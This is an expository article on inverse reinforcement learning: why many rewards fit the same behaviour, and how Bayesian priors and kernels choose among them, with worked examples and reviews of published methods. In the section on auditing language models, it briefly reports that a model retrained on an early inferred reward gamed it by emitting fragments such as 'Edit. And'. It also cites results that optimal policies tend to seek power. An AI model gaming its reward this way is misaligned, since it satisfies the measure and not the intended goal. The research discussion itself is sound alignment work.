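# How priors and inductive biases choose among rewards that fit the same behaviour

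## Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing the agent might do, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, the algorithm starts with a record of behaviour, such as that of a driver, a pilot or a mouse in a maze, and returns a reward function that would explain it.

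Engineers like the method because many tasks are easier to demonstrate than to specify. Others want the reward itself because, unlike a copy of the behaviour, it might let them predict what the agent would do if its circumstances changed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this hope to Lucas's critique of economic forecasting, which holds that decision rules change with the environment, so patterns fitted to old behaviour predict new behaviour poorly. Economists have worked on almost the same problem for decades, inferring the utilities of workers and customers from their choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard econometric model, dynamic discrete choice, and the entropy-based model common in IRL reduce to the same equations.

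Any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of rewards. Ng and Russell (2000) called this central difficulty degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gave the first formal treatment of the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because it makes every behaviour optimal.

### States, actions and the demonstrator

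The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and chooses an action a, and the dynamics give the probability of each next state s′. The reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

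Two further quantities carry most of the argument. The value V(s) of a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on. The action value Q(s,a) is what the agent can expect if it takes a now:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

where E averages over the possible next states. An action can be attractive because it pays now or because it leads somewhere good, and behaviour depends only on the sum. Most of the trouble with IRL starts here.

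To infer a reward from a policy, an observer also needs a model of how the demonstrator turns reward into behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that most algorithms assume one of three models. An optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest action value. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses by a softmax over the same optimal action values, with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), so better actions are more likely but never certain. A soft-optimal demonstrator maximises reward plus the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random the policy is. This also produces a softmax, but over action values that account for the demonstrator's own randomness at later steps. Using any of these models assumes that the observer knows how the demonstrator departs from perfect rationality. If the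 observer doesn't know this, the reward is even more ambiguous.

Noisy (soft-optimal) demonstrators reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, a perfect demonstrator shows which action is best but not by how much. If a noisy demonstrator picks the better action four times in five, that frequency shows how much better the action is. The soft-optimal case is therefore the most favourable one for studying the ambiguity, since any ambiguity that remains there also remains with an optimal demonstrator.

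### The feasible set

Give the entropy term a weight of one. The soft-optimal policy is then π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where V now counts entropy along with reward. Taking logarithms, substituting the expression for Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

with ν written in place of V, because the observer sees the policy and has no view of the values behind it.

For any function ν, the observed policy π is soft-optimal for the reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]. Rearranging gives r(s,a) + γE[ν(s′)] = log π(a|s) + ν(s). If we exponentiate both sides and sum over the actions, the right side becomes exp ν(s), because the probabilities sum to one. So ν satisfies the equation that defines the soft-optimal value function for r. That equation has only one solution, so ν is that value function and π is the soft-optimal policy for r. Cao and colleagues prove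 this, and also that no reward outside this form gives the same policy. Rewards of this form make up the feasible set, a notion that *Reward Compatibility* (2025) traces back to Ng and Russell.

With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers in the reward undetermined, one for each state, and those are the values of ν.

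Any two members of the feasible set differ by what the field calls potential shaping. Take some function Φ of the state, the potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step. The agent collects γΦ(s′) on arriving in a state and pays Φ(s′) back on leaving it one step later, when discounting has made the two amounts equal. Everything cancels along the way except the potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes this out: shaping moves the total for every policy by the same constant. (Going from one ν to another is shaping with Φ equal to the old ν minus the new.)

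In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied shaping as a way to give a learner hints during training without changing which behaviour is optimal. They also showed that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, such shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal behaviour when nothing is known about the environment. Because these hints don't change the optimal behaviour, an observer who sees only that behaviour cannot tell whether the reward includes them.

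### A two-state example

An invented example illustrates this numerically. It has two states, X and Y, and two actions, stay and switch, which always succeed. The discount factor is 0.5. A soft-optimal expert tends towards Y, switching from X with probability 0.8 and staying in Y with probability 0.8.

The natural logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223 and that of 0.2 is −1.609, so the formula gives

- r(X,stay) = −1.609 + 0.5ν(X)
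- r(X,switch) = −0.223 + ν(X) − 0.5ν(Y)
- r(Y,stay) = −0.223 + 0.5ν(Y)
- r(Y,switch) = −1.609 + ν(Y) − 0.5ν(X)

These are four rewards with two free numbers. Here are three ways to fill them in, with figures rounded to three decimals.

| Reading | ν(X) | ν(Y) | X,stay | X,switch | Y,stay | Y,switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y is good | 3.219 | 5.991 | 0 | 0 | 2.773 | 2.773 |
| X is bad | −2.326 | 0.446 | −2.773 | −2.773 | 0 | 0 |
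| The moves themselves matter | 0 | 0 | −1.609 | −0.223 | −0.223 | −1.609 |

On the first reading, the expert seeks Y, which gives a reward of 2.773 per step, and is indifferent to X. On the second, it avoids X, which gives a reward of -2.773 per step, and is indifferent to Y. Both readings fit the behaviour exactly because the reward for being in Y is 2.773 higher than for being in X in each case. The expert reaches either state one step later, so the discount halves this difference to 1.386, which is the logarithm of 4. A softmax turns that into odds of four to one, or probabilities of 0.8 for Y and 0.2 for X.

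The first two rewards differ only by a constant, so they are the same reward as long as the process runs forever. Under the reward in the third row, both states have the same value, so the expert does not care where it ends up. Instead, it prefers certain moves, switching when in X and staying when in Y. Adding a constant cannot turn this reward into either of the first two, yet it produces exactly the same probabilities.

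A perfect expert, one that always switched from X and always stayed in Y, would constrain the reward less. Its behaviour requires only that r(X,stay) be at most the average of r(X,switch) and r(Y,stay), and that r(Y,switch) be at most 1.5 r(Y,stay) − 0.5 r(X,switch). These are two inequalities, whereas the noisy expert's behaviour gave two equations. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies both inequalities. The noisy expert's behaviour rules that reward out, because a soft-optimal agent would then choose each action half the time.

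### Constants, scale and places never visited

The formula already includes the free constant, since adding c to ν in every state adds (1 − γ)c to every reward. This leaves behaviour unchanged only if the process can never end. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) require the potential to be zero in terminal states, where the process stops and pays nothing more, so the constant can no longer be added to every state. In the two-state example, ignoring the entropy term, the constant matters if the expert can also exit. Exiting is as good as staying in Y if the reward penalises X, but no better than being stuck in X if it rewards Y instead.

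An optimal demonstrator's behaviour does not determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare scale to a choice of units: rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, an observer can infer the scale from the noise in its behaviour, but only if the observer knows the weight on entropy, because doubling both the rewards and that weight produces the same behaviour. The figure of 2.773 above assumes a weight of one.

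Behaviour also reveals little about rewards in states the demonstrator never visits. Skalse and colleagues show that which states these are depends on the demonstrator. One who gives every action some probability will eventually visit every state it can reach, so only unreachable states are missing from the record. An optimal demonstrator may also skip states it could have entered, and the rewards there can take almost any value, as long as they don't make entering those states the better choice. For example, an optimal demonstrator that starts in Y and stays there never shows what it would do in X.

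### What more data can settle

Because real records are finite, part of the uncertainty in any inferred reward is sampling error. Cao and colleagues note that counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state gives an estimate that converges on the true policy. In the two-state example, the true log-odds of switching are 1.386, and an estimate from 100 visits to X would have a standard error of about 0.25. With 10,000 visits, the standard error would fall to about 0.025. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a general result of this kind for soft-optimal models whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. The squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

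However, they measure that error by weighting each direction in the space of rewards by the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves in that direction. Where a whole line of rewards produces identical behaviour, the fit does not worsen at all, so a mistake along that line has zero weight. The guarantee is sound, but it covers only the part of the reward that behaviour can reveal and does not narrow ν. Kang states that state-action rewards are identified only up to shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is".

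Cao and colleagues show that the reward can usually be identified up to a constant from the behaviour of two soft-optimal agents that share it but have different discount factors or sufficiently different dynamics. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the expert in the two-state example would switch from X with probability 0.92 if Y is good or X is bad, because the future weighs more, but still with probability 0.80 if only the moves matter. Observing this probability would rule out either the third row of the table or the first two, but would not distinguish the first two from each other.

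Amin and Singh make the same distinction. They call ambiguity experimental if new environments can remove it, and representational if it survives every experiment. Representational ambiguity covers scale, constants and the reward that is the same everywhere. They assume that the agent is optimal, that rewards depend only on the state, and that the observer can design the environments. That last assumption is reasonable for a psychologist building mazes, but much less so for someone with a fixed archive of driving data. Adding demonstrators in a single environment is a more modest remedy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) take several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared level of imperfection, and keep only the rewards compatible with all of them. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, but it shrinks the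 set only under certain conditions, and Kim and colleagues still need another strategy for the remaining ambiguity.

For some purposes this ambiguity doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate prove that every reward in the feasible set of a soft-optimal demonstrator ranks all policies in the same order, so any of them can be used to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the environment where it was observed. This guarantee no longer holds if the dynamics change. But a program that must return a single reward has to choose ν somehow, whether through a prior over rewards, a penalty on complexity, a list of features, the design of a neural network, or a convention. The demonstrations fit every candidate equally well and give no reason to prefer one, so we still need to explain what determines the reward returned and why we should think it is the right one.

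## How the prior decides in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

One way to choose among rewards that fit the demonstrations is to state in advance how plausible each one is. Bayesian IRL does this with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, which it updates to a posterior using the demonstrations. Because the posterior is also a distribution, a user can see that several rewards remain possible. But demonstrations change the relative probability of two rewards only if those rewards predict different behaviour, and rewards in the same feasible set never do.

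### From demonstrations to a posterior

The standard version dates from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the expert as Boltzmann-rational, with action probabilities proportional to exp(αQ\*(s,a)). Here Q\* is the optimal action value and α expresses confidence in the expert's skill. The expert follows one fixed policy, so the likelihood of the whole record is the product of these probabilities over its steps. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. (The 2007 paper treats the sum that normalises these probabilities as a constant. Later papers compute it for each reward, and it does matter: without it, a reward would look more probable simply for being larger.)

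Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend only on the state, to avoid overfitting. In most of their priors, each state's reward is independent of the others, and they propose four such priors.

| Prior on a state's reward r | Density proportional to | Belief it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | a constant, between −Rmax and Rmax | Nothing is known beyond the range |
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/2σ²) | Most rewards are small and very large ones are extremely rare |
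| Laplace | exp(−abs(r)/2σ) | Most rewards are close to zero, but a few may be large |
| Beta | 1/√(x(1 − x)), with x = r/Rmax | Each reward is near the bottom or the top of its range |

They intend the Beta prior for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. But the density they give is symmetric, so a state is as likely to have a reward near the maximum as near the minimum. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that even the uniform prior gives some policies more weight than others.

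The posterior has no convenient formula, because finding Q\* for even one reward means solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Lay a grid over the space of rewards, start at a random point and compute the optimal policy there.
2. Pick a neighbouring point at random and compute the current policy's action values under the new reward, which is cheap.
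3. If some other action now looks better in any state, repair the policy. This usually takes only a few steps, since the reward has barely changed.
4. Move to the new point with a probability equal to the ratio of the two posterior densities, or with certainty if the new density is higher. Otherwise stay.

In the long run the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited rewards estimates the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior the number of steps the walk needs grows only as the square of the number of states, provided that Rmax shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of states. They consider this condition harmless because rescaling rewards doesn't change the optimal policy, but rescaling does change the likelihood when α is fixed. With rewards this small, a record with about as many steps as there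 are states can change the prior density only by a bounded factor, so the guarantee doesn't cover sharply peaked posteriors.

They also prove that the posterior mean reward is enough for choosing a policy. A fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore has the smallest expected loss.

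The experiments used random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian. One simulated expert had learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the best policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk with a uniform prior came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's original algorithm, and its policies lost less value. In a 16-state problem, the sampled rewards were also distributed much like the generated rewards that had led to the same trajectory.

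### What unlimited data leave to the prior

Two rewards from the same feasible set give every possible record the same likelihood. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of their posterior densities therefore equals the ratio of their prior densities, however long the record is. More data move the posterior towards the feasible set, where the likelihood is highest, but within the set the posterior keeps the shape of the prior.

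Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to the action values of a Boltzmann-rational expert leaves the likelihood unchanged. Each state can have its own constant, so there is one free number per state, as in the feasible set derived in the previous section for a soft-optimal expert.

In the two-state example, suppose that the prior on each of the four rewards is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Its density falls as the sum of the squared rewards grows, so the MAP reward, the one with the highest posterior density, is the member of the feasible set closest to zero. Minimising the sum of squares over ν gives two equations:

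1.5ν(X) − ν(Y) = 0.223 and 1.5ν(Y) − ν(X) = 1.609

The solution is ν(X) = 1.555 and ν(Y) = 2.110, and the reward is

- r(X,stay) = −0.83
- r(X,switch) = 0.28
- r(Y,stay) = 0.83
- r(Y,switch) = −0.28

A flat slice through a Gaussian is Gaussian, so this is also the posterior mean. It matches none of the three readings in the earlier table. It gives about 0.28 for being in Y and another 0.55 for landing there, and subtracts the same amounts for X. The prior penalises the squares of the rewards, so it favours explaining the behaviour with several small rewards over a few large ones. "Y is good" fits the behaviour just as well, but its sum of squares is 15.4 instead of 1.5, so its density is about a thousand times lower. With a prior standard deviation of 10, its density would be only 7% lower.

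More data does not shrink the posterior's spread along the feasible set. Even with infinite data, the posterior standard deviation is 0.55 for r(X,stay) and r(Y,stay), and 0.84 for the two switching rewards. The posterior gives a 63% probability that switching from X has a positive reward, and further demonstrations will not change this. If the true reward is "Y is good", both actions in Y have a reward of 2.77. The 90% intervals are −0.07 to 1.73 for staying in Y and −1.65 to 1.10 for switching from Y, so both exclude the true value, and more data will not correct this.

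Restricting the reward to states, as Ramachandran and Amir do, removes most of this freedom before the prior is applied. Only r(X) and r(Y) are left, and the expert's behaviour fixes their difference at 2.773. The Gaussian prior then gives r(X) = −1.39 and r(Y) = 1.39, splitting the difference equally between X being bad and Y being good. A Beta prior over a range from 0 to 4 would instead favour the two extremes, where either r(X) = 0 or r(Y) = 4.

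### The posterior mean or the MAP reward

Choi and Kim argued in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that the posterior mean is a poor summary because it can imply behaviour unlike the expert's. Their example is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 1 at the right end, 0.1 at the left end and 0 in between, so the optimal expert always takes the first action. Choi and Kim give the algorithm this behaviour and the three middle rewards, and centre Gaussian priors on the true values of the other two. Even so, the optimal policy for the posterior mean takes the wrong action in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, it is wrong in the two leftmost states. The MAP reward gives the right policy in both cases.

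The rewards that make a given policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so an average of such rewards also satisfies them. But the softmax likelihood makes rewards that violate these inequalities less probable without ruling them out. The posterior mean includes those rewards too, so it can also violate the inequalities.

This does not contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. If the posterior is right, some of its weight belongs on rewards under which the expert made mistakes, so the best choice may be to depart from what the expert did. Choi and Kim's objection is strongest when we know that the expert is optimal, but then the softmax is the wrong model of the expert. The MAP reward also has a weakness, because the peak of a density moves when the coordinates change. A search for the most probable action values can therefore end at a different reward from a search for the most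 probable rewards. For a soft-optimal expert and unlimited data, the choice between the mean and the MAP reward no longer affects behaviour, because both lie in the feasible set.

Choi and Kim also showed that several earlier algorithms are equivalent to MAP estimation. They write the likelihood as exp(βf), where f measures how well a reward fits the recorded behaviour, and then find the f and the prior that reproduce each algorithm.

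| Algorithm | What f measures | Implied prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories | How far the expert's value falls short of the optimum | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same shortfall, optionally squared | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The learned policy's worst feature total relative to the expert's | Uniform |
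| Policy matching | Squared difference between the learned and observed policies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Log-probability of the trajectories | Uniform |

None of these methods was presented as Bayesian, but each selects the reward that Bayesian inference would select under a particular prior. Ramachandran and Amir had already found that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP reward under a Laplace prior, which penalises the absolute size of rewards.

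For their main test, Choi and Kim divided gridworlds into regions, gave each region a reward weight drawn from a Gaussian with variance 0.1, and supplied ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. The results below are for a 24 × 24 grid. Weight error is the distance between the learned and true weights, and value lost is how far the learned policy falls short of optimal under the true reward.

| Estimate | Prior | Weight error (36 weights) | Value lost (36 weights) | Weight error (144 weights) | Value lost (144 weights) |
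|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 | 5.67 | 0.80 |
| MAP | Uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 | 8.46 | 0.57 |
| Mean | Gaussian | 0.86 | 2.21 | 1.36 | 0.54 |
| MAP | Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.16 | 1.30 | 0.45 |

With the Gaussian prior, the MAP reward is better than the posterior mean on both measures, but this doesn't hold for the uniform prior, although Choi and Kim describe the MAP reward as consistently better. With the uniform prior, the MAP weights are further from the true weights than the mean's are, and on a 32 × 32 grid with 64 weights the MAP policy also loses more value (1.63 against 0.35).

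With 36 weights, switching the MAP estimate from the uniform to the Gaussian prior cuts the weight error from 4.45 to 0.83 but barely changes the value lost. Setting every weight to zero, without using the demonstrations, would give an error of about 1.9. The reward found with the uniform prior is therefore further from the truth than this guess, yet it still leads to nearly optimal behaviour. This can happen because the regions cover the whole grid, so adding the same constant to every weight does not change which behaviour is optimal. The Gaussian prior had a large advantage here because Choi and Kim drew the true weights from it.

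### When the kernel is the prior

An independent prior treats the reward in one state as uninformative about the reward in any other. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, also from 2011, drop this assumption. A Gaussian process is a joint Gaussian distribution over the rewards of all states, and a function called the kernel determines how strongly any two of them are correlated. Their basic kernel is

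k(x,x′) = β exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

where x and x′ list the features of two states. States with similar features get similar rewards. The weight λᵢ controls how much feature i matters, and at zero the feature has no effect. For rewards with wide flat regions and sharp edges, Levine and colleagues offer a second kernel that stretches the feature scale around an edge.

A small change to the two-state example shows what the kernel decides. Keep the Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1, but let the rewards of the two actions in the same state have correlation ρ. With unlimited data the posterior means are

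| ρ | X,stay | X,switch | Y,stay | Y,switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.83 | 0.28 | 0.83 | −0.28 |
| 0.9 | −1.27 | −1.02 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| 1 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The rewards in all three rows reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. The first gives a small reward for switching out of X in itself, while the other two penalise the switch, so the expert makes it only to reach Y.

Levine and colleagues fit the kernel's parameters and the rewards together, so the data influence the prior. If nothing else constrains the fit, the objective rises without limit as the rewards and their prior variance shrink towards zero together, and the procedure selects a reward of zero everywhere. Levine and colleagues prevent this with a further prior on the kernel's parameters, and add a penalty that favours using few features.

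One test of the Gaussian process method used a 32 × 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The true reward was positive near both of two particular colours, negative near only the first and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more demonstrations, the learned rewards consistently led to policies as good as those from the true reward, including in new grids with the objects rearranged. Maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward did worse, although a Laplace prior on its weights helped. In a driving simulator where the demonstrator drove fast except near police vehicles, the Gaussian process method was only modestly better than the alternatives on the original road when all methods used discrete features, but much better on new roads. The demonstrations barely distinguished between these rewards, and the differences became clear only when the environment changed.

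Levine and colleagues chose these tasks because linear rewards work badly on them, and they expect the simpler methods to do about as well when good features are already known. So the results show that a kernel helps when it suits the true reward, but they don't provide a way to tell from demonstrations alone whether it does.

### Scaling up without testing the prior

PolicyWalk is too slow for large problems, and later work has concentrated on speed. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AVRIL, which replaces sampling with two neural networks. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward, the other estimates action values, and a constraint keeps the two consistent. The prior is a Gaussian process with mean zero and variance one, which they chose for simplicity. They show that a standard normal prior adds half the square of the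 implied reward to the training loss, so it pulls every reward towards zero. They tried no other prior. They applied AVRIL mainly to intensive-care records, where nobody knows the true reward, so they judged it mostly by how well it predicted doctors' decisions.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, which returns to sampling but searches over action values. Computing a reward from action values takes little more than a subtraction, whereas the reverse requires planning. On a grid of 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds per effective sample, compared with 246 seconds for PolicyWalk. The prior was an independent Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 10 on the small grids, and a Gaussian process with length scales set by hand for control tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft. The paper does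 not compare priors either.

One of their small grids has the same ambiguity about exits described in the previous section. The expert walks to a terminal corner that pays 10. After 50 steps of demonstration, the posterior still allows the corner's reward to be positive or slightly negative, though negative only if the other states' rewards are too. On the same grid, AVRIL gave much narrower distributions and made the true rewards of the goal and of a dangerous square extremely unlikely, mainly because it keeps only one estimate of the action values.

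Bajgar and colleagues (2026) measured this overconfidence on 100 random grids. The 90% intervals contained the true reward about 89% of the time for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. Their new method, QVIRL, matched ValueWalk while scaling to Atari games, partly because it models how the uncertainties in different action values are correlated. But both the true rewards and the prior in this test were Gaussian. When the prior matches the process that generates the rewards, an exact posterior has the right coverage by construction. The test therefore shows that ValueWalk and QVIRL compute the posterior accurately, but not how either would do with a mistaken prior. In the two-state example, a mistaken prior permanently put two of the four true rewards outside their intervals.

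Few studies vary the prior while holding the demonstrations fixed, and the comparisons that exist are side results. Choi and Kim's table is the clearest. Levine and colleagues compare maximum entropy IRL with and without a Laplace prior. Ramachandran and Amir tried uniform, Gaussian and Ising priors on simulated adventure games in which an agent looks for treasure and avoids traps. The Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, links the rewards of neighbouring states, and it recovered the rewards significantly better than the other two. In this comparison and in Choi and Kim's, the researchers had matched the winning prior to the way they generated the problems.

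### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply Bayesian IRL to language models to check what objective a model has been trained to pursue. Their experts are models they trained by reinforcement learning to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, so the true objective is known. For each prompt, they pair a completion from the expert with one from the original model. They treat the prompt as the state and the whole completion as a single action, after which the episode ends.

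The reward of a completion o is θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a fixed list of features taken from the language model's internal states and θ is a list of weights. The prior on θ is a zero-mean Gaussian. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one completion to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior with a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent. They process the data in five rounds and use each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

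For Llama-3.2-1B, the inferred reward ranked the expert's completion higher in 75% of pairs and scored a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one 83% of the time. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 77% and 92%. Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. It fell from −196 after one round of inference to −897 after five sequential rounds, which they interpret as a reduction in non-identifiability. Pairwise accuracy hardly changed (76.0% and 75.2%).

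The form of the reward excludes most of the ambiguity before any data arrive. In a one-step problem, the feasible set from the previous section reduces to r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s), with one free constant for each prompt. A reward that depends only on the completion cannot include that constant. It also cannot include shaping between successive words, because the whole completion counts as one action. The remaining uncertainty is about θ, and more pairs can reduce it wherever the features of the paired completions differ. If the true objective is not linear in these features, the posterior can become arbitrarily narrow around a wrong reward. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form is restrictive and that weak features can hide the structure of a task.

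The log-determinant is also a poor measure of ambiguity. In the two-state example, going from 100 to 10,000 visits to each state lowers it by about 9, even though the spread along the feasible set stays the same. An approximation that treats the rewards as independent is worse, because it sets each reward's spread to what would remain if all the others were known. It can shrink to a point while the exact posterior stays wide. After 10,000 visits to each state, it would give standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03, when the true values are 0.55 to 0.84.

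Splitting the data into rounds cannot add information either, since exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior in five steps as in one. If the single round used all the pairs, the extra contraction came from the approximation or from longer training; if it used fewer, the contraction reflects more data. The contraction is also smaller than it looks, because if θ has one weight for each of the 2,048 hidden dimensions of Llama-3.2-1B, the change from −196 to −897 means that the typical weight's standard deviation fell by only about 16%.

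Two other tests by Bou and colleagues are more informative. In the first, they inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and used the posterior variance of the reward to separate the altered cases from clean ones. The variance scored 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, while a toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58. This supports using the variance as a warning about unfamiliar inputs. In the second, they retrained the original model on the inferred reward. With the posterior from the first round, the model learned to game the reward by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With posteriors from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. This is good evidence that training on the later rewards reduces toxicity on prompts of this kind, though a different reward that ranked the completions in the same order could also have passed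 the test.

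## Why a uniform prior over rewards is not neutral

An observer who knows nothing about the expert's goals might give every reward within some range the same probability, which is one of the priors that Ramachandran and Amir proposed. Lazzati and Metelli show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that this prior favours some policies over others. Policies that are optimal for a larger share of the rewards are more likely under it, even before the expert has done anything.

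### From equal rewards to unequal policies

Their Proposition 3.1 states that when every reward lies between −1 and 1, some environments have two deterministic policies that are optimal for different volumes of rewards. The proof uses an environment with two states and two actions. In state 1, action a₁ stays and action a₂ moves to state 2. State 2 has no exit, but its two actions may have different rewards.

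The possible values of the four rewards form a hypercube with volume 2⁴ = 16. There are four deterministic policies, so equal shares of that volume would be 4 each. As the discount factor approaches 1, only long-run rewards matter. Staying in state 1 then earns r₁₁ for ever, while leaving earns the better of r₂₁ and r₂₂ for ever. The agent collects r₁₂ only once, when it leaves, so r₁₂ has no effect.

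| Policy | Optimal when | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in 1, take a₁ in 2 | r₁₁ ≥ r₂₁ ≥ r₂₂ | 8/3 |
| Stay in 1, take a₂ in 2 | r₁₁ ≥ r₂₂ ≥ r₂₁ | 8/3 |
| Leave 1, take a₁ in 2 | r₂₁ is the largest of the three | 16/3 |
| Leave 1, take a₂ in 2 | r₂₂ is the largest of the three | 16/3 |

Lazzati and Metelli compute the first volume by integration, but counting also works. Three independent uniform rewards have six equally likely orderings, and the first policy is optimal under only one of them, so its volume is a sixth of 16. Leaving is optimal for two thirds of all rewards because state 2 offers two chances at a high reward, while staying offers one. The bias towards leaving grows with the discount factor γ, since staying is optimal for a share 1/2 − γ/6 of rewards.

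The two-state example from the earlier sections has a similar bias. With γ = 0.5 and rewards uniform between −1 and 1, staying in both X and Y is optimal with probability 14%, while each of the other three deterministic policies is optimal with probability 29%. Staying in both states is optimal only if the two rewards for staying are fairly close. Otherwise, moving to the better state gives a higher return.

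*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) explains why a uniform prior is often biased towards keeping options open. Suppose one action leads to copies of all the states another action leads to, plus others. Take any reward that favours the smaller set. Swapping the rewards of matching states gives a reward that favours the larger set, so at least half of all such rearrangements favour it. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), suggests this tendency can be so strong that perhaps only one in a million state-based rewards makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die at once. An observer with a uniform prior who saw a player do this would at first take it for a mistake. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to choose a good reward, so real rewards are not random draws.

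The bias depends on the environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the flat prior gives all deterministic policies the same weight on average if the transition probabilities are also uniformly random. Swapping the labels of two actions turns one policy into another but doesn't change the distribution over environments. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) uses the same symmetry to extend a result about what an optimal policy reveals about its environment to every prior that relabelling leaves unchanged. But in IRL the observer usually knows the environment, and a particular environment rarely has this symmetry.

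State-only rewards make the problem worse. Lazzati and Metelli's example of this has the same dynamics as the two-state example. Always switching and always staying are each optimal only if r(X) = r(Y). The set of rewards that satisfy this equation has zero volume, so a uniform prior gives both policies zero probability. Any other prior with a density does the same, so no such prior over state-only rewards can treat the four policies equally.

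### The bias for noisy experts

Proposition 3.2 extends the result to soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts. The rewards that fit one exact set of action probabilities form a thin slice of the hypercube, so Lazzati and Metelli compare the sizes of these slices. With one state, two actions and an entropy weight of one, a reward fits if r₁ − r₂ equals the log-odds of the first action. For an expert who chooses each action half the time, the slice runs from corner to corner and has length 2, measured along one reward axis. For an expert who takes the first action a third of the time, the length is 2 − log 2, or about 1.31.

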